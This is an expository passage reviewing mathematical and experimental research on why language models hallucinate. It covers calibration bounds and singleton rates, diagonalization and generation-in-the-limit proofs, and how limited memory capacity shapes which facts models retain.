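The size of this slope is δ. If the model generates texts in T 90% of the time and the source produces them 80% of the time, the slope is 0.1, and reducing s lowers the loss. Bringing the model's share down to 80% lowers it by about 0.06 bits per text. If δ is well above zero, a simple adjustment would therefore improve the model, much as in the repair argument of Błasiok and colleagues.

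A small δ is a weak requirement because it compares the model with the source at only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would meet it with no knowledge. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone with samples of the training text and the model's output could estimate δ by counting how many of each lie above the threshold.

The slope argument uses the loss on new text from the source. A model that copied random documents from an error-free corpus would never state a falsehood, and its loss on the corpus would be very low. But it would assign zero probability to every document outside the corpus, so its loss on new text would be infinite and its δ would equal the missing mass. Language models that make only one pass through their training text have little chance to become such copiers.

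In this argument, the errors come from fitting the distribution of text, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time. Hallucination is often blamed on models starting sentences they cannot finish truthfully, but Kalai and colleagues reply in their 2025 preprint that, computation aside, any distribution over whole texts can also be written as a series of next-word predictions. Kalai and Vempala add that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy.

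### A singleton rate of 20%

Theorem 3 applies this to facts without a pattern. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks evenly from a list of possible answers, independently of every other question. The source sometimes answers a question and sometimes says "I don't know", and both count as valid. A question is a singleton if exactly one of the N training examples answers it, and sr is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

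$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where min |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

An answer that never appears in the corpus cannot have influenced the model, so the proof, in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues' paper, can treat it as if it were chosen at random after training. Suppose the model, acting as judge, would accept k of the 365 possible birthdays for some unseen person. The chance that it rejects the true date is (365 − k)/365, and the chance that it accepts a random false one is k/365. Half the test dates are true and half are false, so the judge is wrong half the time whatever k is. If unseen questions like this make up 20% of the source, err_iiv is at least about 10%, and doubling it gives 20%. The term containing N allows for unlucky draws.

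Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and the corpus has 100 million examples. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.5 percentage points. The third is 1.5, which leaves a lower bound on the error rate of about 18% minus δ. Theorem 3 also describes a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises the answers it has seen and guesses evenly on the others. Its error rate in this example is at most 20.1%, so the lowest possible error rate with perfect calibration is between about 18% and 20.1%.

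With 10,000 examples the third term is 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative and rules nothing out. It becomes positive at around 330,000 examples. Models trained on smaller corpora are no less prone to falsehoods, but the constants in the proof are too loose to show it.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as meaning that a 20% singleton rate should lead to hallucinations on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary leaves out the correction terms, and it could also suggest that the model is wrong about one person in five. The theorem weights each question by how often it comes up in the source. If most questions are about Einstein and other famous people, the model could be wrong about most people's birthdays and still have an error rate of 20%.

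### How realistic the premises are

The proof assumes that the training corpus contains no errors, but every real corpus does. Kalai and colleagues expect misprints and myths in the corpus to raise the model's error rate, so the assumption favours the model. They don't prove a bound for a corpus with errors.

The assumption that facts have no pattern is more of a simplification. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day. A model could learn their habits and avoid some errors. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions of the bound for mild patterns, where some unseen statements are up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The correction for the ratio of facts to falsehoods then grows by a factor of r. Facts also overlap. For example, the sentence about Wilkins's sandwich implies that she has eaten at Salumeria. Kalai and Vempala accept that such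 complications might lower the minimum error rate in practice, for instance if models hallucinate less when documents contain several facts.

We don't know how high the singleton rate is in practice. Both papers illustrate their bounds with assumed rates rather than counting singletons in a real corpus. Kalai and Vempala argue that the rate need not fall to zero as corpora grow, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once. Obituaries and town meeting minutes, for example, contain many details that appear nowhere else.

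Counting singletons would be hard, partly because the theory assumes that there is only one way to state each fact. If three pages give the same birthday in different words, a program that compares strings will count three singletons instead of none. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a fact that appeared five times into one that appears once. The singleton rate then rises even though the source contains no more unseen facts, and Turing's estimate no longer applies because the corpus is no longer a random sample.

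The theorem also doesn't explain some well-known hallucinations, such as the references to books and articles that models have often invented. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a typical reference appears on a web page, in a CV and in several indexes, and few references are singletons. Both papers conclude that these hallucinations must have another cause, perhaps the model's limited capacity. The bound does fit the fact that models make more errors about obscure birthdays than about the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in the corpus and which models rarely get wrong.

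Evidence that δ is small is mostly indirect. Kalai and colleagues cite studies that found base models well calibrated, but say those studies measured "related forms" of calibration. The multiple-choice and question-answering tests measure confidence calibration, and a model can do well on them even if its δ is large. The low log loss of base models on new text is better evidence, because if δ were 20%, a simple rescaling could reduce that loss.

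The bound also assumes that users ask questions as often as those questions come up in the source. Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors would be even more common if this assumption were false. That seems right for people who turn to a chatbot because they couldn't find an answer elsewhere. But if users mostly asked about celebrities, the error rate could be well below the bound.

### What abstention does to calibration

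Suppose the source always gives a date when it mentions someone's birthday, and 20% of the questions are about people missing from the corpus. Three models always answer the other 80% correctly but respond differently to questions about the missing people.

| Response to unseen birthdays | False answers, of all questions | δ | Confidence calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over the year | 19.9% | 0 | perfect |
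| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 20% | perfect |
| Picks one date for each person and gives it 100% | 19.9% | 19.9% | poor: its 100% answers are right 80% of the time |

The model that abstains breaks distributional calibration because it answers "I don't know" in a fifth of cases, and that answer never appears in the source. It still has perfect confidence calibration, since it gives dates only when it is certain and those dates are always right. The model that guesses evenly also has perfect confidence calibration, since it gives each guess a probability of 1/365 and one guess in 365 is right.

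The theorem therefore implies that a model cannot both avoid falsehoods and match the distribution of the source. In the example with 100 million training examples, a model that never errs must have a δ of at least 18%, though its confidence need not be any less accurate.

This is easy to miss because all these papers use "calibrated" for the distributional property. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should not hallucinate and "hence should be poorly calibrated", which is true of δ but would be alarming if it referred to confidence. Miao and Kearns (2025) also mix the two senses in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, an experimental test of the theory. They introduce calibration in the confidence sense but then calculate a quantity that compares the model's distribution with the source's.

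Adding "I don't know" answers to the corpus doesn't remove the bound, because Theorem 3 already allows for them. People wrote "I don't know" about facts they didn't know, and those aren't the same facts that are missing from the corpus. Suppose that in the source, 70% of answers to birthday questions give a date and 30% are "I don't know", whoever the person is. A calibrated model matches these rates for everyone, so for a person missing from the corpus, it outputs "I don't know" 30% of the time and a made-up date the other 70%.

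However, the bound applies to text sampled from the model, and greedy decoding could give a different error rate. For an unseen person, this model gives "I don't know" a probability of 30% and each date about 0.2%, so choosing the most likely answer would always produce an abstention. For a person in the corpus, the correct date has a probability of 70% and would be chosen. The same probabilities would then yield no falsehoods. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because δ is large for the decoder's output even though it is zero for the model's own distribution.

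The trick may fail in practice. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so if every date came after the words "She was born on", that opening would have 70% of the probability and the decoder would choose it over "I don't know". Also, few web pages that raise the question of someone's birthday go on to say that the writer doesn't know it.

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", since developers can reduce hallucination after pretraining, with some loss of calibration. A heading in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues reads "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They give the example of a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. "Inevitable" is a little strong even for base models, because the theorems apply only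 as far as training has made δ small.

### Does giving up calibration help?

The third model in the table had neither kind of calibration and was wrong just as often as the one that guessed evenly. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) worked out which departures from calibration do help. They use Kalai and Vempala's framework and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement not in its training data.

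Since all the training data is true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, meaning that it produces statements missing from the corpus. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates. Let K be the largest number of facts that the source could contain, and |U| the number of possible statements missing from the corpus. By regularity, each missing statement has the same chance of being true, which is at most K/|U|. If K is a million and |U| is a trillion, that chance is at most one in a million. Their theorem then implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

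The paper also proves a bound that holds with even higher probability, by considering two ways a model might try to avoid falsehoods. It can spread its probability over many new statements, but then most of that probability goes to falsehoods because truths are so rare. Or it can put a lot of probability on one new statement, which is almost certainly false because the model had no basis for choosing it. Either way, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. That guarantee is very weak when K is a million, so the 99.99% result is more informative.

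One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds rests on weaker assumptions than their main one, but it includes a correction that grows with the size of the corpus. That left open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination under those weaker assumptions. Das and Srivastava's results rule this out as long as the model keeps innovating.

In this framework, a model that gives up calibration avoids hallucination only if it says nothing new. It can repeat known facts, or say "I don't know" if that appears in the training data. But the framework counts anything that could not come from the source as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it correctly multiplied two numbers that are never multiplied on Wikipedia. The result is reasonable for facts such as birthdays and lunches, but it doesn't establish a limit on reasoning.

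Das and Srivastava tested the link on a small scale. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They labelled about 900 of the generated texts by hand and also used four language models as judges. The share of texts that were new closely matched the share that the judges rejected. However, the judges only had to decide whether a text could be a review, so the test detected gibberish, not falsehood. Small n-gram models tend to write gibberish when they depart from their training text. A modern language model can write a new, sensible review every time, so its share of new texts would be high and its share of rejected texts low. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

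### Testing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns tested the theory on film records from IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They could set the singleton rate to almost any value by repeating some records more often than others before drawing 10,000 training examples. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, and had each model generate 10,000 records.

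The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% when there were no singletons to about 50% when every example was a singleton. The direction of this trend agrees with the theory. Miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. The calibration term matters much more at the top of that range, where a perfectly calibrated model would have been wrong nearly all the time.

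Some of these errors occur simply because a bigram model chooses the year based only on the genre, so it can easily attach the year of one drama to another. A model with a longer memory would avoid that mistake with the same training data. Miao and Kearns report that such models hallucinated less, although the relationship between the three quantities stayed the same.

They then deliberately made the models worse calibrated. After training a bigram model, they picked some of the training records and added one extra count for every pair of neighbouring items in them. This made the model overconfident about those records without changing the singleton rate. The effect disappeared when they did this to the whole training set, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

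Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformer language models, the type behind today's chatbots, on short biographies and repeated some of the examples. Across the experiments, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% while accuracy stayed about the same. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. Ordinary training gradually improved accuracy but left hallucination high. They conclude that developers should reconsider the practice of removing all duplicates from training data.

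The result supports the theory's claim that a model can produce fewer falsehoods by giving up some distributional calibration. Das and Srivastava's work suggests that the method worked because the extra copies shift probability towards records the model has already seen, so it generates fewer new ones. The test was not fully independent, since the reviewers listed in the published paper have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

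It is less clear how much the method would help someone who asks a chatbot a question. Nobody gave the bigram models a subject, so they could reduce their errors by generating more statements about films they had learned well. But a user who asks for Ilse Varga's birthday has chosen the subject, and if the corpus never mentions that date, repeating other people's birthdays won't supply it.

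## Other impossibility proofs and what "inevitable" means in them

The bounds proved by Kalai and his colleagues apply only to the extent that training has made δ small. Several other proofs don't involve calibration, and some cover every computer program, however it was trained. These proofs define hallucination differently, and most don't establish how often it happens, though people often cite them as evidence that nobody can eliminate it.

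### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to each input string. A ground truth function, f, gives the only correct answer to each string. Training shows the model more and more strings with their correct answers, and each stage produces a new version of the model. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every version gives a wrong answer, plausible or not, to at least one of the infinitely many possible strings.

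The proof uses diagonalization, which the mathematician Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

1. Take any set of models that a program can list one after another, such as all models whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input length. Xu and colleagues say that this includes every existing language model. Merge the models and their training stages into one list, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
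2. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Draw a table with a row for each model version and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
4. Go down the diagonal. Let f(s₀) be anything other than h₀'s answer to s₀, let f(s₁) be anything other than h₁'s answer to s₁, and continue in the same way.

With three versions and yes-or-no answers, the table might look like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
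|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | no |
| h₁ | yes | **yes** | no |
| h₂ | no | no | **no** |
| f | no | no | yes |

Every version disagrees with f in its bold cell, however long the list is. If f(sᵢ) is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the versions from h₀ to hᵢ, each version makes infinitely many errors. For example, h₅ is wrong about s₅ and every question after it.

No program can list all the programs that always give an answer, so this construction doesn't produce one computable truth function f on which every possible model makes errors. Xu and colleagues instead give each model its own f. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that there is a single f on which all models make errors. No program can compute that f, because such a program would itself be one of the models and would make no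 errors.

The function f is constructed only to contradict the models and doesn't describe any real subject. Xu and colleagues argue that their result carries over to real models because the formal world is part of the real one. This step is weak because the proof gives no reason to think that chemistry or people's birthdays behave like f. But they also prove that for any set of truth functions that a program can list, some model can learn each function in the set without error. The first theorem therefore rules out a model that would be right in every conceivable world, but no one needs a model to do that.

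They also name some tasks that take too long for current models, such as listing every string of n letters made from "a" and "b". There are 2ⁿ of these strings, so the work eventually exceeds what any model can do if its running time is limited to a power of n. In tests between December 2023 and May 2024, five models from the Llama and GPT families all failed at n = 7. But the correct answer is only 128 strings, or 896 characters, and a short program can print it instantly. The theory is about how the work grows with n, so it doesn't explain why the models failed at n = 7.

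Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever f gives a different answer. Xu and colleagues relax this in a remark, accepting that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that once a model answers a question from outside its training data, some f makes that answer wrong. This is a much weaker claim, because it means only that the answer is wrong in some possible world. The database system that Kalai and colleagues describe still makes no errors in the actual world.

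Xu and colleagues exempt models that use databases or other tools, since these supply information about f beyond the training examples. This exemption is too broad. A fixed database or a calculator is part of the program, so the diagonal argument also applies to the combined system. The argument fails only if the outside source can supply the outputs of f.

### Infinitely many errors that users almost never meet

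Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument but reply that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many questions, but it gives users a wrong answer only about one time in a million.

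They prove that some training method can make the error rate as low as anyone likes, whatever the truth function is and however often users ask each question. The method needs enough training examples with correct answers, drawn at random from the same distribution as the users' questions. The proof uses a "rote memorizer", which stores every question it sees with its answer and returns an empty string, counted as an error, for any other question. There are only finitely many short questions, and very long ones are rare, so with enough examples the memorizer has seen nearly everything users will ask.

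This can take an impractical amount of data, because the number of examples in the proof grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Their proof assumes nothing about language or the truth, so they don't take the result as a forecast for real models. They conclude that successful methods have to exploit the structure of real language.

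Both theorems hold for the same models, but the reply undermines the use of the diagonal argument to explain why chatbots make mistakes. If a chatbot often gets things wrong, the cause must be its data, its algorithm or the computation available to it.

The reply is less reassuring about birthdays. The memorizer makes errors only on questions missing from its training data, so its error rate is at most the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. Suzuki and colleagues let the training data grow until the missing mass is nearly zero, whereas Kalai and Vempala consider the corpus at hand. The two results describe the same problem with different amounts of data. Suzuki and colleagues set the earlier work aside because they describe it as concerning training data whose distribution differs from the real one, but Kalai and Vempala draw their corpus from the same source that defines the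 facts.

### Valid output at the cost of range

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies an easier task than a chatbot's, because the generator chooses what to produce instead of having to respond to whatever a user asks. A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order it likes, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator produces a string of its own and gets no feedback on whether it is valid. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid and new.

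Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, even for quite simple lists, no method can always identify the language the adversary picked.

At step t, the algorithm takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a string revealed so far. It marks a remaining candidate as critical if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate earlier in the list, so each critical candidate lies inside the one before. The algorithm then generates from the last critical candidate. If a candidate listed before the true language lacks one of that language's strings, the algorithm discards it when the adversary reveals that string. The true language therefore eventually becomes critical and stays critical. From then on, the last critical candidate is either the true language or part of it, so every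 string in it is valid.

The algorithm never detects when it has reached this point. To avoid invalid output, it may have to keep moving to smaller and smaller parts of the true language, which makes its output valid but narrow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every method has to narrow its output in this way.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that it does for most lists. The paper requires the generator to produce nothing invalid and to have breadth, meaning it can eventually produce every valid string it hasn't seen.

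A small example with integers shows the conflict. The valid numbers are either all the integers from some minimum upward or all the integers. The valid numbers seen so far are 4, −2 and 7.

A cautious generator produces only unseen numbers above the lowest example. It is never wrong, because any candidate that contains −2 also contains −1, 0, 1 and so on. If −2 is the lowest valid number, the generator also has full breadth. But if all whole numbers are valid, it always misses the infinitely many numbers below its lowest example.

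A generator that generalizes more broadly also produces −3. If −2 is the lowest valid number, −3 is an error, and no later example will reveal it, because every valid number is consistent with the theory that all numbers are valid.

Switching between caution and boldness doesn't help the generator. The adversary can reveal −2 and larger numbers until the generator's range is exactly the unseen numbers from −2 upwards. A generator with both validity and breadth must eventually reach this range, because −2 might be the lowest valid number. The adversary then does the same with −3, then −4, and so on forever. Every whole number eventually appears, so all of them were valid, but the generator has repeatedly returned to a range that omits infinitely many of them.

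Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for every list on which Gold's identification task is impossible, even if the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. Their proof covers all models that write one token at a time. They report that later work, both their own and Charikar and Pabbaraju's, extended the result to other kinds of generator. They also cite an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops producing invalid output and still covers a substantial part of the true language, so a model that gives up full breadth can still be useful.

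A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but it gives up breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". Corrections can remove the trade-off between validity and breadth. If the generator is told that −3 is invalid, and −2 has already appeared as a valid example, then the valid numbers must begin at −2. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with labelled examples of invalid strings, validity and breadth are compatible for every countable list. They take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. However, the theorem assumes that the labels are always right and eventually cover every string, while human raters see a tiny sample and sometimes approve falsehoods.

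### What training data cannot settle

In the number example, the learner starts with a list that contains the truth. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch* that a learner with only the training data cannot reliably learn to avoid hallucination, even if all the data is true and there are only two hypotheses to choose between. True examples don't show what is invalid. Two models might fit the same true texts equally well and invent different things beyond them, and the texts alone wouldn't show which inventions were false.

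Wu and colleagues propose building in assumptions that match the actual facts. They restrict the possible sets of facts to a class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of statements for which the class still allows every combination of true and false. If birthdays are unrelated to one another, learning a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next one, and the VC dimension grows with the number of people. If the facts follow a rule with a few adjustable numbers, the dimension is often small, and examples can settle the rest. However, the assumptions have to be correct, and the training data doesn't guarantee that they are.

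This result must concern models that go beyond their training data, because a model that only repeated true texts would never produce a falsehood. It rules out a general guarantee but does not predict how often a model trained on ordinary text will be wrong.

### Which proofs concern compression

In each of these proofs, "inevitable" refers to something different.

| Proof | What is inevitable | Does it depend on the prediction loss? | Does it survive abstention? | Does it bound how often errors occur? |
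|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | a minimum error rate, if the model matches its source | yes, as the reason δ is small | only if abstaining leaves δ small | yes |
| Xu and colleagues | a wrong answer in some possible world | no | not if the model declines every unseen question | no |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | invalid output or missing range | not formally | yes, since a model that abstains gives up range | no |
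| Wu and colleagues | the lack of a guarantee from data alone | no | not if the model only repeats true texts | no general rate |

The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues doesn't mention a loss, but their definition of breadth is closely related to one. They base it on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the gap between a model's expected log loss and the entropy of the text. If a model gives zero probability to a text that the source can produce, this gap is infinite, and arithmetic coding has no interval for encoding the text. A compressor that has to handle anything from its source therefore needs breadth. Validity corresponds to the same divergence with the model and the source swapped, which is infinite if the model can produce something that the source cannot. Ordinary training doesn't minimise this reversed divergence.

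So when a learner can't have both breadth and validity, log loss favours breadth. Language models usually go further and give every token a nonzero probability. This lets them compress any text, but it also means that sampling could in principle produce any falsehood. By the strict standard of Kalavasis and colleagues, such a model hallucinates even if it produces a false sentence only once in 10³⁰ attempts. Their result helps explain why compression doesn't reduce the probability of falsehood to zero, but establishing a minimum rate still requires the theorems of Kalai and colleagues.

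The results of Xu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues give no reason to blame compression in particular. Xu and colleagues explicitly leave the training objective open, and their argument would also apply to a program trained only on rewards for correct answers, or to one written by hand. The limit that Wu and colleagues found comes from what the examples leave undecided, so replacing log loss with another way of fitting the same examples wouldn't remove it.

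## Limited storage: what a model does with facts it cannot hold

Some of the learners in those proofs memorise every example, but real models don't have room to. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one such model did in 2024, it can hold about one bit per 520 tokens.

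The compression described earlier is lossless because the compressed file corrects whatever the model predicts badly. A chatbot answers from the model without that file, so the model is a lossy copy of the corpus. The training loss largely determines which information is missing.

### What a rare fact is worth

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses made-up biographies in which a birth date can take 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 values. A model that knows nothing about the person has a loss of about 16 bits on the date (log₂ 67,200), and a model that has stored the date has a loss near zero. Storing it therefore takes about 16 bits of memory and saves about 16 bits of loss each time the date comes up. Over a billion tokens, the savings are:

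| Times the date appears | Total saving | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 bits | 0.000000016 bits |
| 10,000 | 160,000 bits | 0.00016 bits |

Both averages are small next to a loss of 2 bits per token. But the two dates take up the same memory, and storing the common one saves 10,000 times as many bits as it uses, while storing the rare one saves only as many as it uses. Even a minor punctuation habit can be a better use of memory than the rare date. Suppose the habit takes 1,000 bits to store and lowers the loss by 0.001 bits on one token in a hundred. It then saves 10,000 bits over the billion tokens. The same memory would hold about 60 birth dates that each appear once, which would save only 1,000 bits in total.

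*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats the choice of what to store as a knapsack problem, in which an ideal learner fills a fixed capacity with whatever lowers the loss most per unit of capacity. When developers mix fact-rich text with ordinary web text, the facts become worth learning only once their share of the mixture, or the model's capacity, passes a threshold. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) uses a model of how text arises to reach a similar conclusion, that language models learn syntax first and then facts, starting with the most frequent.

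Model behavior below the threshold matters more for truthfulness. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) describes an experiment from that compression study with 400,000 synthetic profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right about only 40% of the people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. The models still wrote grammatical profiles with false details. They had learned that a profile contains a birthplace, which takes little space to store and is useful every time, without learning where each person was born.

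The same pattern had already appeared in models trained on web text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned the entities in both a question and its answer, and found that accuracy depended on this count. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger than those of the time to reach competitive accuracy. Models have grown a great deal since then, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe persistent failures on low-frequency knowledge.

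These failures are in addition to those the singleton rate predicts. A fact that appears five times is not a singleton, but it may still fall below the threshold.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. They chose almost all of these details at random, so they could calculate the fewest bits a model must hold to predict them as accurately as it did. Models held about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times in varying wording, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

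They conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The comparison assumes that those sources, which total about 20 billion words, contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate from earlier work, that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

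The number of exposures may be a tighter limit than the number of parameters. Each invented biography carries roughly 50 bits, so 14 billion bits would cover about 280 million people. Showing each biography 1,000 times, at about 70 tokens each, would take around 20 trillion tokens for biographies alone.

Other text in the corpus also reduces what a model retains. When one training token in eight came from useful biographies and the rest from junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though it still saw each fact 100 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text, much as a web address might precede a page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Most of the lost capacity was evidently still available, but the model needed a cue about where to use it.

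Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They calculated how much the trained model shortened the encoding of each training sequence and added up the savings, which averaged 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit. On ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more data, they stored less about each passage and more about patterns that carry over to new text. A model's loss on new text can therefore fall while its memory for details gets worse.

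These figures vary between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter for very small transformers that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a frozen model. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters held at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, whereas Guo and Li found only 0.17 to 0.27 in their adapters. The measurements differ in how long training lasted and in what counts as stored, so a model's nominal capacity does not reliably indicate how many obscure facts it has kept.

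### Training on a known list of facts

When a commercial model doesn't know a fact, we usually can't tell whether the fact was missing from its training data or the model failed to retain it. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, removed this uncertainty by training models only on entries from Google's knowledge graph. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Each entry appeared once per pass through the training data, and the models then had to supply the object for a given subject and relation. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched no object that the training data gave for that subject and relation.

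Larger models and longer training reduced hallucination on a fixed set of facts. But reducing the rate to about 5% on facts seen in training required a model about ten times larger than is usually considered optimal for that amount of data, and at least 20 passes over the data instead of the usual one or few. For a given model and number of passes, adding more facts made the results worse, whereas more text usually improves them. On facts outside the training set, no model's hallucination rate fell below 50%, and very long training eventually raised it.

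The last 5% probably did not come from a shortage of storage. The smallest dataset had about 6.5 million entries, so the largest model had over 200 parameters for each one. Even at one bit per parameter, that is far more than a name or a date needs. Decoding explains much of the remainder, since the rate fell from about 5% to about 1.5% at temperature 0. However, at that temperature the model also produced fewer of the right answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a paper.

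Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to spot the false answers. The best detectors were copies of the model with all their parameters trained further. As the models grew and made fewer errors, the detectors did worse on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) and recall (the share of false answers that are flagged). Hron and colleagues conclude that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

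Part of this decline occurs because the measure falls as errors become rarer, even if each error is as easy to recognise as before. A detector that flags answers at random has a precision of 50% if the model is wrong half the time, but only 5% if the model is wrong 5% of the time. Hron and colleagues say in their limitations that this imbalance between correct and wrong answers had a strong effect. Their results show that it is hard to find the few remaining errors without many false alarms, but they don't establish that a larger model's errors look more like truths.

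### A list too long for the memory

Guo and Li prove what kind of error is most efficient when memory is limited. In their setup, a small number of claims are picked at random from a huge set of plausible ones and made true. A model sees the whole list of true claims and must score any claim from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be on the list. Every claim off the list counts as false, so there are no unseen truths to guess, unlike in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. The penalty is log loss.

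One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to give doubtful claims middling scores. Guo and Li prove that neither is optimal. For given average losses on facts and on non-facts, the scheme that needs the least memory gives every fact the same high score. It gives a share q of the non-facts exactly that score too, and gives all other non-facts 0. As true claims become rare among plausible ones, the memory needed approaches

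$$\text{bits per fact} = \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

The logarithm follows from a counting argument. Suppose a rule accepts a random 1/1,024 of all claims. It accepts all n facts with probability (1/1,024)ⁿ, so finding a rule that does would take a search through about 1,024ⁿ of them. Specifying that rule takes 10n bits, or 10 bits per fact. If there are a million false claims for each true one, the rule also accepts about 977 falsehoods per fact.

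These falsehoods have the same score as the facts, so no later check on the score can remove them without removing the facts too. A model could instead use its memory to recognise fewer facts more reliably. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound that covers this case. With 10 bits of memory per fact, a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least one in 1,024 non-facts. If it accepts only half the facts, the minimum falls to about one in 4 million.

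Log loss heavily penalizes this more cautious option if training gives facts and non-facts equal weight. The model that accepts everything on the list has an average loss of about 0.006 bits per claim. The one that forgets half the list has a loss of about 0.69 bits, because it can't distinguish the forgotten facts from falsehoods. So under this loss and weighting, the optimal policy is to give high confidence to some non-facts.

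The result depends on the weighting. When training gives true and false claims equal weight, 99.9% of the claims that receive the high score are true, so a score of 0.999 is calibrated. Among all plausible claims, only about one in 980 with that score is true. If training drew claims at those natural frequencies, the best score for the same group would be about 0.001, and the model would no longer be confident in any of them. Ordinary pretraining doesn't present a balanced set of labelled truths and falsehoods, so the theorem applies most directly to models trained to judge claims, and only by analogy to models that write them.

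Guo and Li used this kind of judge in their experiments, training small transformers to recognise about 15,000 random 15-letter strings. Some non-members did score as high as members. The score distributions carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. Giving facts more weight in training improved recall but sharply increased false acceptances. Adapters trained on 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs) or random 13-digit numbers came within 14–22% of the minimum. The underlying model's earlier training sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

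### Can a model record that it does not know?

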